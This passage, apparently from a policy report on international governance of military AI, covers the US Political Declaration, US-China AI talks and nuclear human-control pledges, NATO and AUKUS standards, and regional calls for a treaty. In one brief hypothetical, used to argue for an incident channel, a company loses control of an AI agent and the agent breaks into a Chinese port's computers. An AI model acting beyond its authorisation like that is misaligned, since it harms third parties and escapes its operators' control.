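Supporters valued the declaration because its measures gave defence ministries practical guidance on testing, training and oversight, and because a government could join without waiting for its parliament. The measures applied to all military AI, so states did not have to agree on what an autonomous weapon was, a question they had argued over in the CCW for a decade. Madeline Mortelmans, a senior Pentagon official, told Breaking Defense that the aim was to build states' ability to meet the standards, so that the declaration was "not just a piece of paper".

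That case is strongest for countries that were only starting to buy military AI. They could learn from the Pentagon's experience before spending money on a system they did not know how to test. But one conference and less than a year of working groups were probably not enough to change much, and the endorsers published too little for anyone to measure the effect.

Javadi and Onderco argued instead that the United States was building a coalition around its own vision of military AI, outside the UN and with China in mind. They pointed to American restrictions on China's access to advanced chips and to the declared aim of defining "irresponsible state behavior." They preferred REAIM, which had China's endorsement at the time and gave companies and researchers a role.

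The evidence on whether the declaration was meant to exclude China is circumstantial. The text does not mention China, any state could endorse it, and endorsing it did not oblige a state to side with the United States in a dispute. Still, the Chinese government had little reason to join a process in which its main rival had written the first draft and led the most technical working group. The declaration could therefore work as an American coalition even if nobody had designed it to exclude China.

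Campaigners mainly objected that voluntary measures would replace a treaty. An official of Stop Killer Robots called the first draft "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years" and an attempt to undermine efforts towards a treaty. An American official told Breaking Defense that the process would not bypass the UN's talks, and argued that disagreement there should not prevent progress elsewhere.

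Endorsing the declaration did not stop states from pursuing a treaty. Austria led a working group and still sponsored the UN resolutions on autonomous weapons, and Ireland later pressed for a protocol in the CCW. However, the campaigners were right about American policy. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* (2026) reports that the United States still opposed binding rules in November 2026. The United States has not kept its own voluntary process going, which weakens its case for voluntary guidelines.

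### Depending on one government

The declaration grew quickly and halted suddenly because the United States led it. Few governments could have recruited 45 others in nine months or offered so much practical experience. But the text did not create a secretariat or make anyone responsible for calling the next meeting, though other endorsers were free to organise one. Rotating the conference among hosts might have spread the responsibility, but the United States suspended the process before the first rotation.

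Javadi and Onderco had warned in February 2024 that the American election could affect initiatives like this one. REAIM lost American support in the same period, but its summits continued. The Netherlands, South Korea and Spain, which ran REAIM, had also endorsed the declaration, so their commitment does not fully explain the difference. Because they already had their own forum, they had little reason to take over an American one that Washington no longer wanted.

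A later US administration could resume the meetings fairly easily, because the text and the list of endorsers still exist. Persuading other governments to assign staff to the work might be harder, now that they have seen it stop after one election.

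## The United States and China, and promises about nuclear weapons

The Trump administration stopped work on the Political Declaration and voted against UN talks on military AI, but it kept discussing AI with China. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed it when they met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. These talks have led to a plan for a channel on AI incidents and, by one American official's account, an understanding about military decisions. In 2024, Xi had already agreed with Joe Biden, Trump's predecessor, on a sentence about nuclear weapons.

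### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Biden and Xi decided to start government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. Officials held the talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to the two governments' accounts, the Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

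Progress on nuclear weapons came separately. Earlier that May, Paul Dean, a State Department official, had publicly invited China and Russia to join the United States, France and the United Kingdom in promising that only people would decide to use nuclear weapons. Xi made the promise together with Biden in Lima on 16 November 2024. Both governments wrote in their accounts of the meeting that the presidents had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The presidents also spoke of developing military AI prudently and responsibly.

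The two countries gave up little by making the promise, since neither had announced any plan to let a machine launch a nuclear weapon. Still, agreement on anything nuclear was unusual, because China had suspended nuclear arms control talks four months earlier in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan.

The Lima sentence covers the decision itself, but the person making it can still depend heavily on a machine. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be a false alarm. If AI software had sorted the data first and presented an attack as nearly certain, an officer in his position might have found it harder to disagree. A president who then ordered a launch would still have kept to the Lima sentence, because a person would have made the decision.

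### Two lists from one summit

Trump's second administration first worked on contact between the two countries' armed forces. In November 2025 the US secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, and the Chinese defence minister, Dong Jun, planned military channels "to deconflict and deescalate" problems, according to *US, China agree to open direct military hotline after Xi-Trump summit* (Pritchett, 2025). The plan concerned military encounters in general.

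US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the United States and China discussed guardrails for AI at the Beijing summit in May 2026, Space War reported. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, several scholars discussed the "uncertain promise" of the new channels for dialogue, and the sociologist Junmin Wang called the meeting almost unfruitful on science and technology.

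The Washington summit of 23 to 25 September 2026 had more specific results, and each government published its own list of them. According to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the two sides agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced the same two steps but called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". The White House also said that both sides had agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout.

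Neither government defined an "incident", which matters more than the difference in names. Berkowitz points out that it was unclear which events would be serious enough for the channel or what one side would tell the other. Bessent later said that each side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), as of 17 November, two days before the leaders met again, the governments still had not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

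A channel of this kind could help armed forces even if it deals with civilian models. Suppose an American company loses control of an AI agent, which then breaks into the computers of a Chinese port. Chinese officers might mistake the intrusion for the start of an attack. A quick warning from Washington would give them another explanation and technical details they could check.

The Chinese list has a separate entry on the armed forces, according to which they agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". They had therefore not finished one ten months after Hegseth and Dong announced their plan. In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw an effort to make stability depend less on the two leaders' personal diplomacy. His point would be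 stronger if the memorandum existed, because officers could then use it whether or not the presidents were on good terms.

The leaders differed about how much to restrict AI. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) describes China's account of the talks, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

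### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said the meeting would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards, Trump, the Chinese government and Bessent gave accounts of the meeting that differed on the military question.

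BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with strong interest but had not gone into a definition. Trump did not explain what the guardrails would be. He also warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

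In China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should coordinate against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The article presents this as Xi's advice about AI in general, and does not describe an agreement on the subject or mention military decisions. It does list a joint decision to draw up an action plan for the wider relationship, so the Chinese government was willing to announce some agreements.

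Bessent is the source for the military pledge, which he described on CNBC on 20 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Neither government included the pledge in the written statements it released after the talks.

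Bessent's phrases describe different promises. If people must take part in "any military decisions", a ship's gun that automatically shoots down missiles might break the rule each time it fires, though navies have used such weapons for decades. If people only have to take part in launching a "major military operation", a general could order an offensive and then leave thousands of drones to choose their own targets. That reading would allow almost everything that states have argued about in the CCW.

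The second reading is more plausible, because Bessent used the word "major" twice and neither country has shown any sign of giving up automatic defences. On that reading, the pledge bars machines from starting a war or a large attack by themselves. That would be useful, but a crisis could also begin with something smaller, such as an autonomous boat ramming a patrol ship. Bessent did not say whether that would count as a major action.

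The treasury secretary may well have reported the conversation accurately. He had just returned from Shenzhen, and his account is compatible with Xi's public call for human control. But his television interview is not an instruction to Chinese officers, and China could deny the pledge without contradicting anything it had published. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

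Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. If both governments' accounts of that meeting included a single sentence like the one from Lima, that would establish that the pledge exists and which version of it they accept.

### The nuclear promise in other forums

Human control over nuclear weapons has now come up in enough forums to compare how the same governments treated it in each. France, the United Kingdom and the United States pledged to maintain it in August 2022, in a working paper for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command and control systems.

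| Text | States | What people are to control |
|---|---|---|
| Working paper, 2022 | France, United Kingdom, United States | All actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use |
| Lima statement, 2024 | China, United States | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Resolution 80/23, 2025 | 118 in favour, 9 against, 44 abstaining | The systems that command, control and communicate with nuclear weapons |

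The 2022 pledge is broader than the Lima statement because it includes the actions that inform a decision, so it would apply to warning software like that in the Petrov example, at least if the software's assessment was critical to the choice. It would still allow AI to help, since human "involvement" in an action does not require people to do all of it.

In resolution 80/23, the UN General Assembly demanded "human control and oversight" of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including any that use AI, until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. The resolution did not demand that states keep AI out of these systems, and like the Assembly's other resolutions on weapons, it created no legal duty.

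France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against the resolution, as did Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, Israel, North Korea and Russia, according to the United Nations. The opponents included six of the world's nine nuclear-armed states, all but China, India and Pakistan. China was the only one of the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty that did not vote against the text.

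### Why the Western powers voted no

The American vote fits the administration's rejection of any UN control over AI. France and Britain must have objected to something in this text rather than to the UN's role in general, because neither voted against or abstained on the two other resolutions on military AI that the Assembly adopted the same day.

One likely reason is the resolution's connection with nuclear disarmament. The Assembly made its demand "pending the total elimination" of nuclear weapons. France and the United Kingdom accept disarmament as a distant goal under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but they resist other states' attempts to set its terms. The voting figures give this explanation some support. Resolution 80/23 received 118 votes, while the other two resolutions on military AI each received more than 160. That day's resolution supporting the treaty that bans nuclear weapons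 received 119, with 45 states opposed. On AI in nuclear command, only nine states voted against and 44 abstained, which suggests that many of the ban's critics did not object strongly to the idea of human control.

The scope of the demand may also have been a problem. Nuclear command systems include radars, satellites, computers and radio links, and many of their routine tasks are automatic. A government can promise that people will take part in every critical action and still let software route messages or filter out false radar signals. "Control and oversight" of whole systems could mean the same thing, but other states could read it as a demand for human supervision at every step. A government can decide what its own promise about its forces means, but accepting the Assembly's wording gives 192 other states grounds to ask how it complies.

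The three governments made their 2022 pledge less useful as a first step toward a general rule by voting against the resolution. A Russian or North Korean diplomat can now point out that the Western powers opposed an Assembly request to do something very close to what they say they already do. The vote did not withdraw the pledge, since a state can accept a principle and reject a particular text about it.

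The three could also have set an example while giving up little, by voting in favour and explaining how they understood "control and oversight". Whether they had a better reason not to do so depends on how one sees the Assembly's role. A nuclear power might have worried that a yes vote would invite a longer list of demands the next year. Most other states, whose people would suffer from a nuclear war they had no part in starting, presumably saw asking for more as the Assembly's purpose.

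China's position has also varied by forum. In September 2024 it declined to endorse REAIM's Blueprint, reportedly because of the sentence on human control over nuclear weapons. Two months later, in Lima, Xi accepted a similar idea in narrower wording, which may have made it easier to accept. China had also negotiated that wording directly with the United States, as an equal, instead of being asked to endorse a host's draft. The United States promised human control in 2022, dropped the promise from the Political Declaration in 2023, accepted it in Seoul and Lima in 2024, and voted against a UN version in 2025.

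Governments disagree less over substance than their votes suggest. None has publicly argued in these debates that a machine should decide to use nuclear weapons. They disagree about how much of the process a promise should cover and who may ask them to make it.

### Hotlines and rules for encounters

Talks between two states work best when the problem is between those two states. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 because important messages had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. The hotline let the leaders ask what was happening before they acted on a guess, and it did not require either side to reduce its forces.

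The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 went further. American and Soviet ships had been following, obstructing and sometimes hitting each other. The two governments agreed that ships watching the other side's vessels would keep a safe distance, and that neither navy would simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other. Officers met every year to go through complaints. The agreement needed no inspectors because each crew could see what the other ship was doing.

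The United States and China could write similar rules for uncrewed ships and aircraft, perhaps by extending their 2014 memorandum on encounters at sea and in the air. An autonomous boat might have to stay a set distance from crewed warships, show a recognisable signal and have an operator who answers calls on an agreed frequency. Each navy would quickly notice if the other's boats came too close, whatever software was steering them.

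A universal forum could also write such rules, which would be useful to other navies, but it would take longer. The American and Chinese navies need the rules most because their ships meet so often in the western Pacific. The two countries also lead the world in AI, so a change in how their armed forces test or use it would affect far more systems than the same change almost anywhere else. Talks between these two countries are less suitable for nuclear weapons, because the United States and Russia own nearly nine-tenths of the world's warheads and Russia had no part in the Lima statement.

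Privacy is another advantage of bilateral talks, since officials can admit to an accident more easily when dozens of delegations are not listening. But it also makes it hard for outsiders to know whether officials have disclosed an accident.

Even a good channel is useless if the other side doesn't answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and China declined. The new AI channel could fail in the same way. A government may ignore a warning because it suspects a trick, or not send one because it fears embarrassment. Agreed categories of incident and regular test calls would help with both problems, because officials would use the channel routinely instead of having to decide in a crisis whether a call was wise.

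### Vagueness, verification and the next leader

Because two governments can approve a sentence quickly, they often leave its meaning open. Washington and Beijing do this on other subjects as well as AI. In May 2026 they agreed on a relationship of "strategic stability", but they define the term differently, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. agreed to strategic stability in Beijing*.

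Biden and Xi would probably not have agreed in Lima if they had first had to define "control", and a short statement can give officials a reason to continue talks. These benefits justify the vague wording only if the talks do continue. Two years later, neither government has published a definition of "control" or said which parts of a nuclear warning system the Lima statement covers.

Neither the Lima statement nor the Shenzhen pledge includes any means of verification. Two-state agreements can have strong checks. Under the New START treaty of 2010, the United States and Russia could each make up to 18 inspection visits a year to the other's nuclear bases. But those inspectors were counting missiles and warheads, and human judgement cannot be checked that way. No nuclear power would let a rival examine the software in its command centre, and even an inspector with full access would learn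 little about how an officer would treat the machine's advice in a real crisis.

States could check some things indirectly. Each could publish its rules on who must approve a launch, describe how it trains officers to question automatic warnings, or invite the other side to a joint exercise with a simulated false alarm. These steps would not prove that a government keeps its promise, but they would make a false promise harder to maintain because many more people would have to act as if it were true.

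The talks also depend on the leaders in office. Biden made the Lima statement two months before the end of his term, and the AI dialogue he had started with Xi never had a second meeting. Trump's dialogue began under a new name in 2026. A new American president could drop that dialogue as easily as Trump's administration suspended the Political Declaration. China has had the same leader throughout, but it too has broken off talks, as it did over Taiwan in July 2024.

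A related weakness is that the two governments discuss AI alongside trade, Taiwan and much else, so a quarrel on one subject can stop progress on another. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The meeting went ahead, and Bessent insisted that competition would not affect the military understanding. That may be true while neither country wants to break its promise, but it would be harder to believe if one of them thought that giving machines more autonomy would win it a war.

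Other countries have no say in this. Japan, South Korea and the Philippines have defence treaties with the United States and lie close to where American and Chinese forces meet. A rule that kept American drones away from Chinese ships could affect how the United States defends these allies, but they can only lobby Washington about it. States without such an alliance have even less influence. The 118 governments that voted for resolution 80/23 had no way to raise their demand in Shenzhen.

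## Alliances, defence partnerships and regional groups

American allies do not take part in talks on AI between the United States and China, but many of them help write working standards for it in NATO and smaller defence partnerships. These groups exist to make their members' forces more capable, and those forces need common standards to operate together. Regional groups in Latin America, the Caribbean and West Africa have little military AI to share, and have used joint statements to press all states to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons.

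### NATO's principles and its review board

NATO has 32 members in Europe and North America and decides by consensus. Its 2021 AI strategy set out six principles of responsible use: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Traceability means that investigators can reconstruct how a system reached its output. Governability means mainly that users can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off. American officials drew on the principles for the first draft of the Political Declaration.

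Engineers can't test software for a principle such as "accountability" without more detailed instructions. NATO's revised strategy of July 2024 therefore calls for standards, assessment templates and review processes, and for test centres that can check whether an AI application complies with NATO's principles. The strategy also brings AI into the planning process through which allies agree what forces each will provide, and encourages companies to design their systems around the principles. *The EU and Military AI Governance* (Creutz, Javadi and colleagues, 2024) identifies standardisation and planning as NATO's main tools for governing AI.

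NATO describes its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board as a forum for allies and the focal point of its work on responsible AI. In slides from May 2024, NATO (2024) said one of the board's tasks was to build trust among the public, innovators and the troops who use the systems. Such a forum can help a defence ministry assess a system, but it has no obvious way to stop a member from buying one.

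On autonomous weapons, NATO follows the CCW's 11 guiding principles, accepts the CCW as an appropriate forum and presents its own principles as a complement to whatever the parties agree there. But under its revised strategy, NATO also aims to use its "convening power to influence international norms and standards". Mexico and Russia have complained at the UN about this sort of influence by like-minded states.

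NATO's six principles are public, but when it revised the strategy it released only a summary with few details, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024). The summary mentions assessment templates but doesn't give their questions or the results a system needs to pass. An outside government can easily copy the principles, but it would learn much more from the tests.

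The alliance has since moved further towards shared systems. Ariga notes that it has adopted a version of Maven, American software for finding targets from the company Palantir. In *The Ankara Summit Declaration* (2026), issued on 8 July, NATO members announced that they were "developing an interoperable transatlantic warfighting cloud and adopting powerful AI models". If many armies use the same data and models, a fault that one overlooks can affect all the others.

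### The AI Partnership for Defense

The Pentagon started the AI Partnership for Defense in September 2020 for countries inside and outside NATO. Thirteen delegations attended the first meeting, including those of Israel, Japan and South Korea. Mark Esper, then the US defence secretary, expected more countries to join and wanted the group to create tools for sharing data and developing systems together, according to The Sociable's *Joint AI Center hosts first-ever AI Partnership for Defense*. The partnership had 16 members by May 2021, as JAIC's *DoD Joint AI Center Facilitates Third International AI Dialogue for Defense* reports, and still had 16 four years later.

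Members exchange experience but do not adopt rules. The first two meetings covered applying ethical principles and preparing data, and the third covered recruiting and training staff. At the eleventh, on 25 June 2025, officials discussed how to choose uses for AI and put them into service, according to the Pentagon's AI office at the time (CDAO, 2025). The partnership still discussed ethics, but its emphasis had shifted towards adoption.

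Outsiders know the partnership mainly through short press releases, which set out no common standard. They can't tell from these whether any army has changed a test or training course because of something it learned there. In 2026 the Pentagon renamed one of its AI offices the Super Intelligence Office, according to Soldier Systems Daily. That office appears to be the partnership's host.

The partnership met five months after the Trump administration took office, although the same administration had stopped work on the Political Declaration. Both initiatives brought defence officials together to compare methods, but the declaration also called for public promises from governments. The partnership required no promises and offered the Pentagon practical help from allies, which probably made it easier to keep.

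### AUKUS

AUKUS is a partnership of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, best known for its plan to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. Its second part, Pillar II, covers other advanced technology, including AI and autonomy. At a British airbase in April 2023, a working group of 70 people ran the partnership's first AI trial, according to Brookes's *AUKUS Pillar II*. The teams used jointly developed AI models on uncrewed vehicles.

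Later trials linked the three forces' equipment more closely. In October 2024 operators in the United States controlled uncrewed systems near Jervis Bay in Australia, and operators at Jervis Bay controlled systems off the American coast, according to the Australian Department of Defence. In July 2025 an Australian patrol aircraft used jointly developed algorithms to search for submarines. The algorithms analysed sound from all three countries' sonobuoys, floating listening devices that aircraft drop into the sea. In March 2026, on Salisbury Plain in England, the partners exchanged sensor and mission data in near real time through a shared command hub.

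The United States Studies Centre's *A menu of AI and autonomy options for AUKUS Pillar II* reports that critics have called Pillar II a "solution in search of a problem", with an agenda too large to produce quick results. In the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS (Advanced Capabilities) Webinar* (2026), David Nockels, the Australian official in charge, rejected the complaint that it had delivered nothing. He listed a year of trials and said the difficulty was that much of the work is secret. He may be right, but a trial shows only that equipment worked once, not that it is in regular service.

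The secrecy also covers standards. The Australian Department of Defence says publicly that the technologies will comply with each partner's international obligations, but it says much less about how the three countries test an AI model or decide that it is ready for use.

In December 2025 the three AUKUS defence ministers repeated their intention to move "full steam ahead", according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Joint Statement, AUKUS Defence Ministers’ Meeting* (2025). On 30 May 2026 they announced Pillar II's first "signature project", which will supply payloads (the equipment a vehicle carries to do its job) for uncrewed undersea vehicles from 2027. Possible uses include surveillance, seabed cable protection, mine clearance and strikes, according to the Australian Submarine Agency's *AUKUS Defence Ministers’ meeting held in Singapore*.

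### How a standard spreads: payloads for undersea drones

The undersea project shows how military cooperation produces standards. Each country will develop payloads for a different purpose, and the other two will be able to buy them. The payloads are to be "interchangeable and integrated", which Nockels called the crux of Pillar II. For example, the Australian navy could carry a British mine-finding payload on Speartooth, a large uncrewed submarine from the Australian company C2 Robotics. The partners had already used Speartooth in late 2025 to test payloads from all three countries.

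The British payload's mountings, power supply and software messages must first match the Australian vehicle's, and the Australian control room must be able to read the payload's reports. The three navies need common specifications, because payloads that needed a different adapter for each vehicle would hardly be interchangeable.

The AI inside the payload creates a harder problem. If its makers trained it on sonar recordings from the North Sea, it might miss mines in the warm, shallow water off northern Australia. The Australians would need to know which data it was trained on and under what conditions it passed its tests. Repeating all the tests themselves would use up much of the time the project is meant to save. It would be quicker to agree with the British on how to run and record tests, so that each navy could rely on the other's results and add only the trials its own waters require.

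Approval rules would have to converge as well. Companies say cyber security accreditation, a government's approval of their protection against hackers, is one of the more serious barriers to working across the three countries. Officials and industry associations want practical proposals by the end of 2026. The governments no longer require individual export permits for most military technology they trade with each other. About 620 Australian organisations have registered for this arrangement, and Australian exports under it have exceeded A$460 million.

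These changes give suppliers a commercial reason to follow the common rules, because a company that does can sell to three navies instead of one. An AUKUS competition on undersea communications and control attracted more than 275 entries from the three countries. Three Australian companies won contracts worth over A$6 million in total for work that will help the partners' vehicles operate together, which gives their competitors a good idea of what future buyers will want.

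Partners outside the group may also adopt its standards. Japan does not belong to AUKUS, but in July 2025 it joined a trial in which operators used underwater sound to give a submerged vehicle new tasks. If the Japanese navy wants its own vehicles to take part in such operations, they will need compatible signals. Japan would then adopt a standard without negotiating a treaty, but would have had less say in it than the three members.

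The last steps have not happened yet. In mid-2026 the governments were finalising the list of payloads, and they do not expect the first deliveries until 2027. A shared standard also spreads less easily if suppliers face a competing one. NATO and the European Union, which share 23 members, are each developing rules for data and testing in defence AI. GLOBSEC's *AI and Allied Defence* warns that the two efforts could diverge and leave allied forces less ready for a crisis.

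### Whose rule applies to a shared weapon

Allies that share tests and connectors may still have different rules on when a weapon is allowed to fire. This raises few difficulties for a mine detector, but the AUKUS project also covers strike payloads. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and Escalation Risks in AUKUS Pillar II* welcomes the project but warns that it brings little-studied escalation risks.

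*The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question* (Oktenli, 2026) argues that NATO has standardised its machines but not the authority under which they act. Suppose one ally's sensors find a target, a second ally's drone attacks it, and a commander from a third has set up the network that connects them. The first ally may require a person to approve every attack, while the second lets its drones attack by themselves inside an agreed area. If the sequence takes seconds, the first ally may discover only afterwards that it helped with a strike its own rules forbid. It may also be unclear which of the three is responsible.

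Oktenli cites a 2021 German coalition agreement as evidence that allies differ. The agreement rejected lethal autonomous weapons that are entirely outside human control, while American policy allows autonomous weapons subject to "appropriate levels of human judgment". The German example is somewhat dated, since a new government took office in 2025, but the larger point does not depend on it. NATO's principles require a system to be governable without stating how much time a person must have to stop it.

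Oktenli proposes that each state declare its limits in a form that software can read, and that a shared system apply the strictest of them by default. The system would record which limit it used, and allies would practise handling disagreements during exercises. The record and the exercises seem worthwhile. The strictest-limit rule is more contentious because, as with consensus in the CCW, one cautious member could restrict everyone. A state that wanted to act faster could keep its best weapons off the shared network. Even then, the allies would learn of the disagreement before a war.

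### When the main supplier changes course

Standards that spread through equipment depend heavily on its supplier. According to *Europeanising NATO* (2026), by the Estonian think tank ICDS, European governments assumed that American policy would stay within the principles the allies had agreed, and that weapons they bought from the United States would continue to comply. The paper argues that the second Trump administration has set aside many of the concerns behind NATO's strategy to compete with China. The principles still stand, but the United States, which makes much of the software, now prioritises speed.

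Ariga compares the problem to the F-35, an American fighter that several allies fly. These allies own the aircraft but rely on software, data and spare parts that the United States controls. Armies that build their AI around American systems would be in a similar position. Their officials could refuse an update that had not passed their own tests, but their systems might then stop working properly with everyone else's.

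ICDS wants European allies to be able to use military AI without the United States and to build their own industry. This would give them the most control but be expensive and slow. Europe may also lack a plan for it. The German Marshall Fund's *From Divergence to Cooperation* finds that the main European strategies, unlike the American AI plan, make no specific recommendations on AI in defence.

Ariga suggests that allies use the United States' dependence on them as leverage. South Korea and Japan are important in chip design and manufacturing, and the Netherlands dominates the supply of some chipmaking equipment. All three could work through Pax Silica, an American-led group on chip and AI supply chains. Members would get access to joint projects and shared computing only if their systems met common requirements for testing, documentation and incident reporting.

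The suggestion applies the AUKUS mechanism to safety. Its weakness is that the United States would have to accept conditions in a group it leads while the Pentagon is trying to remove such requirements at home. European and Asian governments could more easily start by setting conditions on their own purchases. If enough of them asked for the same test records, American companies would have a reason to produce them even if the Pentagon did not require them.

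### Regional statements on autonomous weapons

Costa Rica brought Latin American and Caribbean governments together on 23 and 24 February 2023, a week after the first REAIM summit. They agreed the Belén communiqué, in which 33 states called for "the urgent negotiation of an international legally binding instrument" on autonomy in weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Significant act of political leadership as 33 Latin American and Caribbean States*. The instrument would contain prohibitions and regulations, according to Human Rights Watch's *Digital dehumanization paves way killer robots* (2023). The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations* judges the text significantly stronger than the other joint statements of that month, including the US declaration.

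Article 36's *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty* credits the communiqué with normalising political work outside the CCW and bringing in Caribbean states that were not represented there, although the communiqué did not set out a route to a treaty. Amnesty International's *More than 30 countries call for international legal controls on killer robots* (2023) welcomed the governments' decision to work in other forums while CCW talks were stalled. Both organisations campaign for a treaty.

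The Caribbean Community (CARICOM) went into more detail at a conference in Trinidad and Tobago that September, calling for the "urgent pursuit" of a binding instrument. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Historic Declaration Adopted at CARICOM Conference*, its members want to ban unpredictable or uncontrollable autonomous weapons that can use force without meaningful human control, and any designed or used to attack people. They would regulate other autonomous weapons. The ICRC had been asking for nearly the same two bans.

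In April 2024, officials from the West African group ECOWAS met in Freetown, Sierra Leone, and called for a binding instrument. In February 2025, the defence ministers of ASEAN, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, instead issued a joint statement on cooperation in the use of AI throughout the defence sector. The statement focused on exchanges among ministries.

| Statement | Subject | Main request |
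|---|---|---|
| Belén, February 2023 | Autonomous weapons | Urgent talks on a treaty with prohibitions and regulations |
| CARICOM, September 2023 | Autonomous weapons | A treaty with two specific bans and rules for other systems |
| Freetown, April 2024 | Autonomous weapons | A treaty |
| ASEAN, February 2025 | AI in the defence sector | Practical cooperation among defence ministries |

Differences among ASEAN's members help explain its caution. The Philippines co-sponsored a draft CCW protocol on autonomous weapons in 2023. Singapore has favoured a narrower description of the weapons, covering only those that can identify, select and engage a target, according to Bruun and colleagues. ASEAN works by consensus, and both governments could support a statement on cooperation. Both also buy and operate advanced equipment, so practical advice on AI may be more useful to them than to a Caribbean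 state with a small coast guard.

### A small group working for a universal treaty

The Latin American, Caribbean and West African statements come from groups with restricted membership, but they call for a treaty open to every state. The groups did not try to write a regional ban, which would have changed little because few of their members have autonomous weapons and the countries developing them would have stayed outside it. These governments can contribute numbers, so they took their proposal to forums where the number of supporting states matters.

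Members of the regional groups were soon active in the CCW. On 11 May 2023, less than three months after the Belén conference, 14 states submitted the draft protocol that the Philippines supported. Nine were Latin American, and two others, Nigeria and Sierra Leone, belong to ECOWAS. Twelve of the 42 states that supported Brazil's 2025 statement in favour of negotiations were from Latin America and the Caribbean.

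None of the 42 belongs to CARICOM, which can exert influence much more easily at the General Assembly. CARICOM's *First Committee General Debate* (2023) records that Jamaica's ambassador addressed the First Committee on behalf of 14 CARICOM states four weeks after the conference in Trinidad and Tobago. One speaker can represent all of them there, which helps governments that can spare few diplomats for disarmament, and each state still has its own vote.

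Members of an alliance can still support a treaty. Seventeen of the 42 states in the 2025 statement belong to NATO, including France, Germany and Italy. They develop military AI with the United States but disagree with it about what should follow the CCW's discussions. The statement deliberately left open whether the new instrument should be binding, whereas the Belén Communiqué had called for a binding one. This probably helped to bring in the larger military powers.

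Regional positions can also weaken when governments change. Argentina co-sponsored the draft protocol in May 2023, and a new president with very different views on foreign policy took office that December. In 2025 Argentina did not join the 42-state statement and abstained on the General Assembly's resolution on autonomous weapons.

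## Weapons treaties and coalitions outside the consensus forums

Governments have twice given up on reaching consensus in the CCW and negotiated a weapons ban elsewhere. They banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, both times without the largest users and producers. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons often cite these bans as models. Diplomats have also bypassed blocked talks by putting the Arms Trade Treaty to a vote in the General Assembly, and by forming coalitions on weapons smuggling and private military companies without writing a treaty.

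### The mine ban of 1997

An anti-personnel mine explodes when a person steps on it or comes near it, sometimes decades after a war. By 1996 more than 40 states supported a total ban, but the CCW's parties agreed only on stricter rules at the review conference that ended in May that year. Some governments wanted to move the issue to the Conference on Disarmament, the UN's negotiating body for arms treaties, which also decides by consensus. Canada instead invited the states that favoured a ban to meet in Ottawa.

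Maslen and Herby (1998), in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*, describe what followed as members of the ICRC's delegation to the final talks. At the end of the Ottawa meeting in October 1996, the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, asked all governments to return before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. This surprised the delegates, since only about 50 governments had publicly supported a worldwide ban. Austria circulated a draft within weeks, and a core group of governments from several regions pushed the process forward:

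- **December 1996:** The General Assembly urges states to negotiate a ban, by 157 votes to 0 with 10 abstentions.
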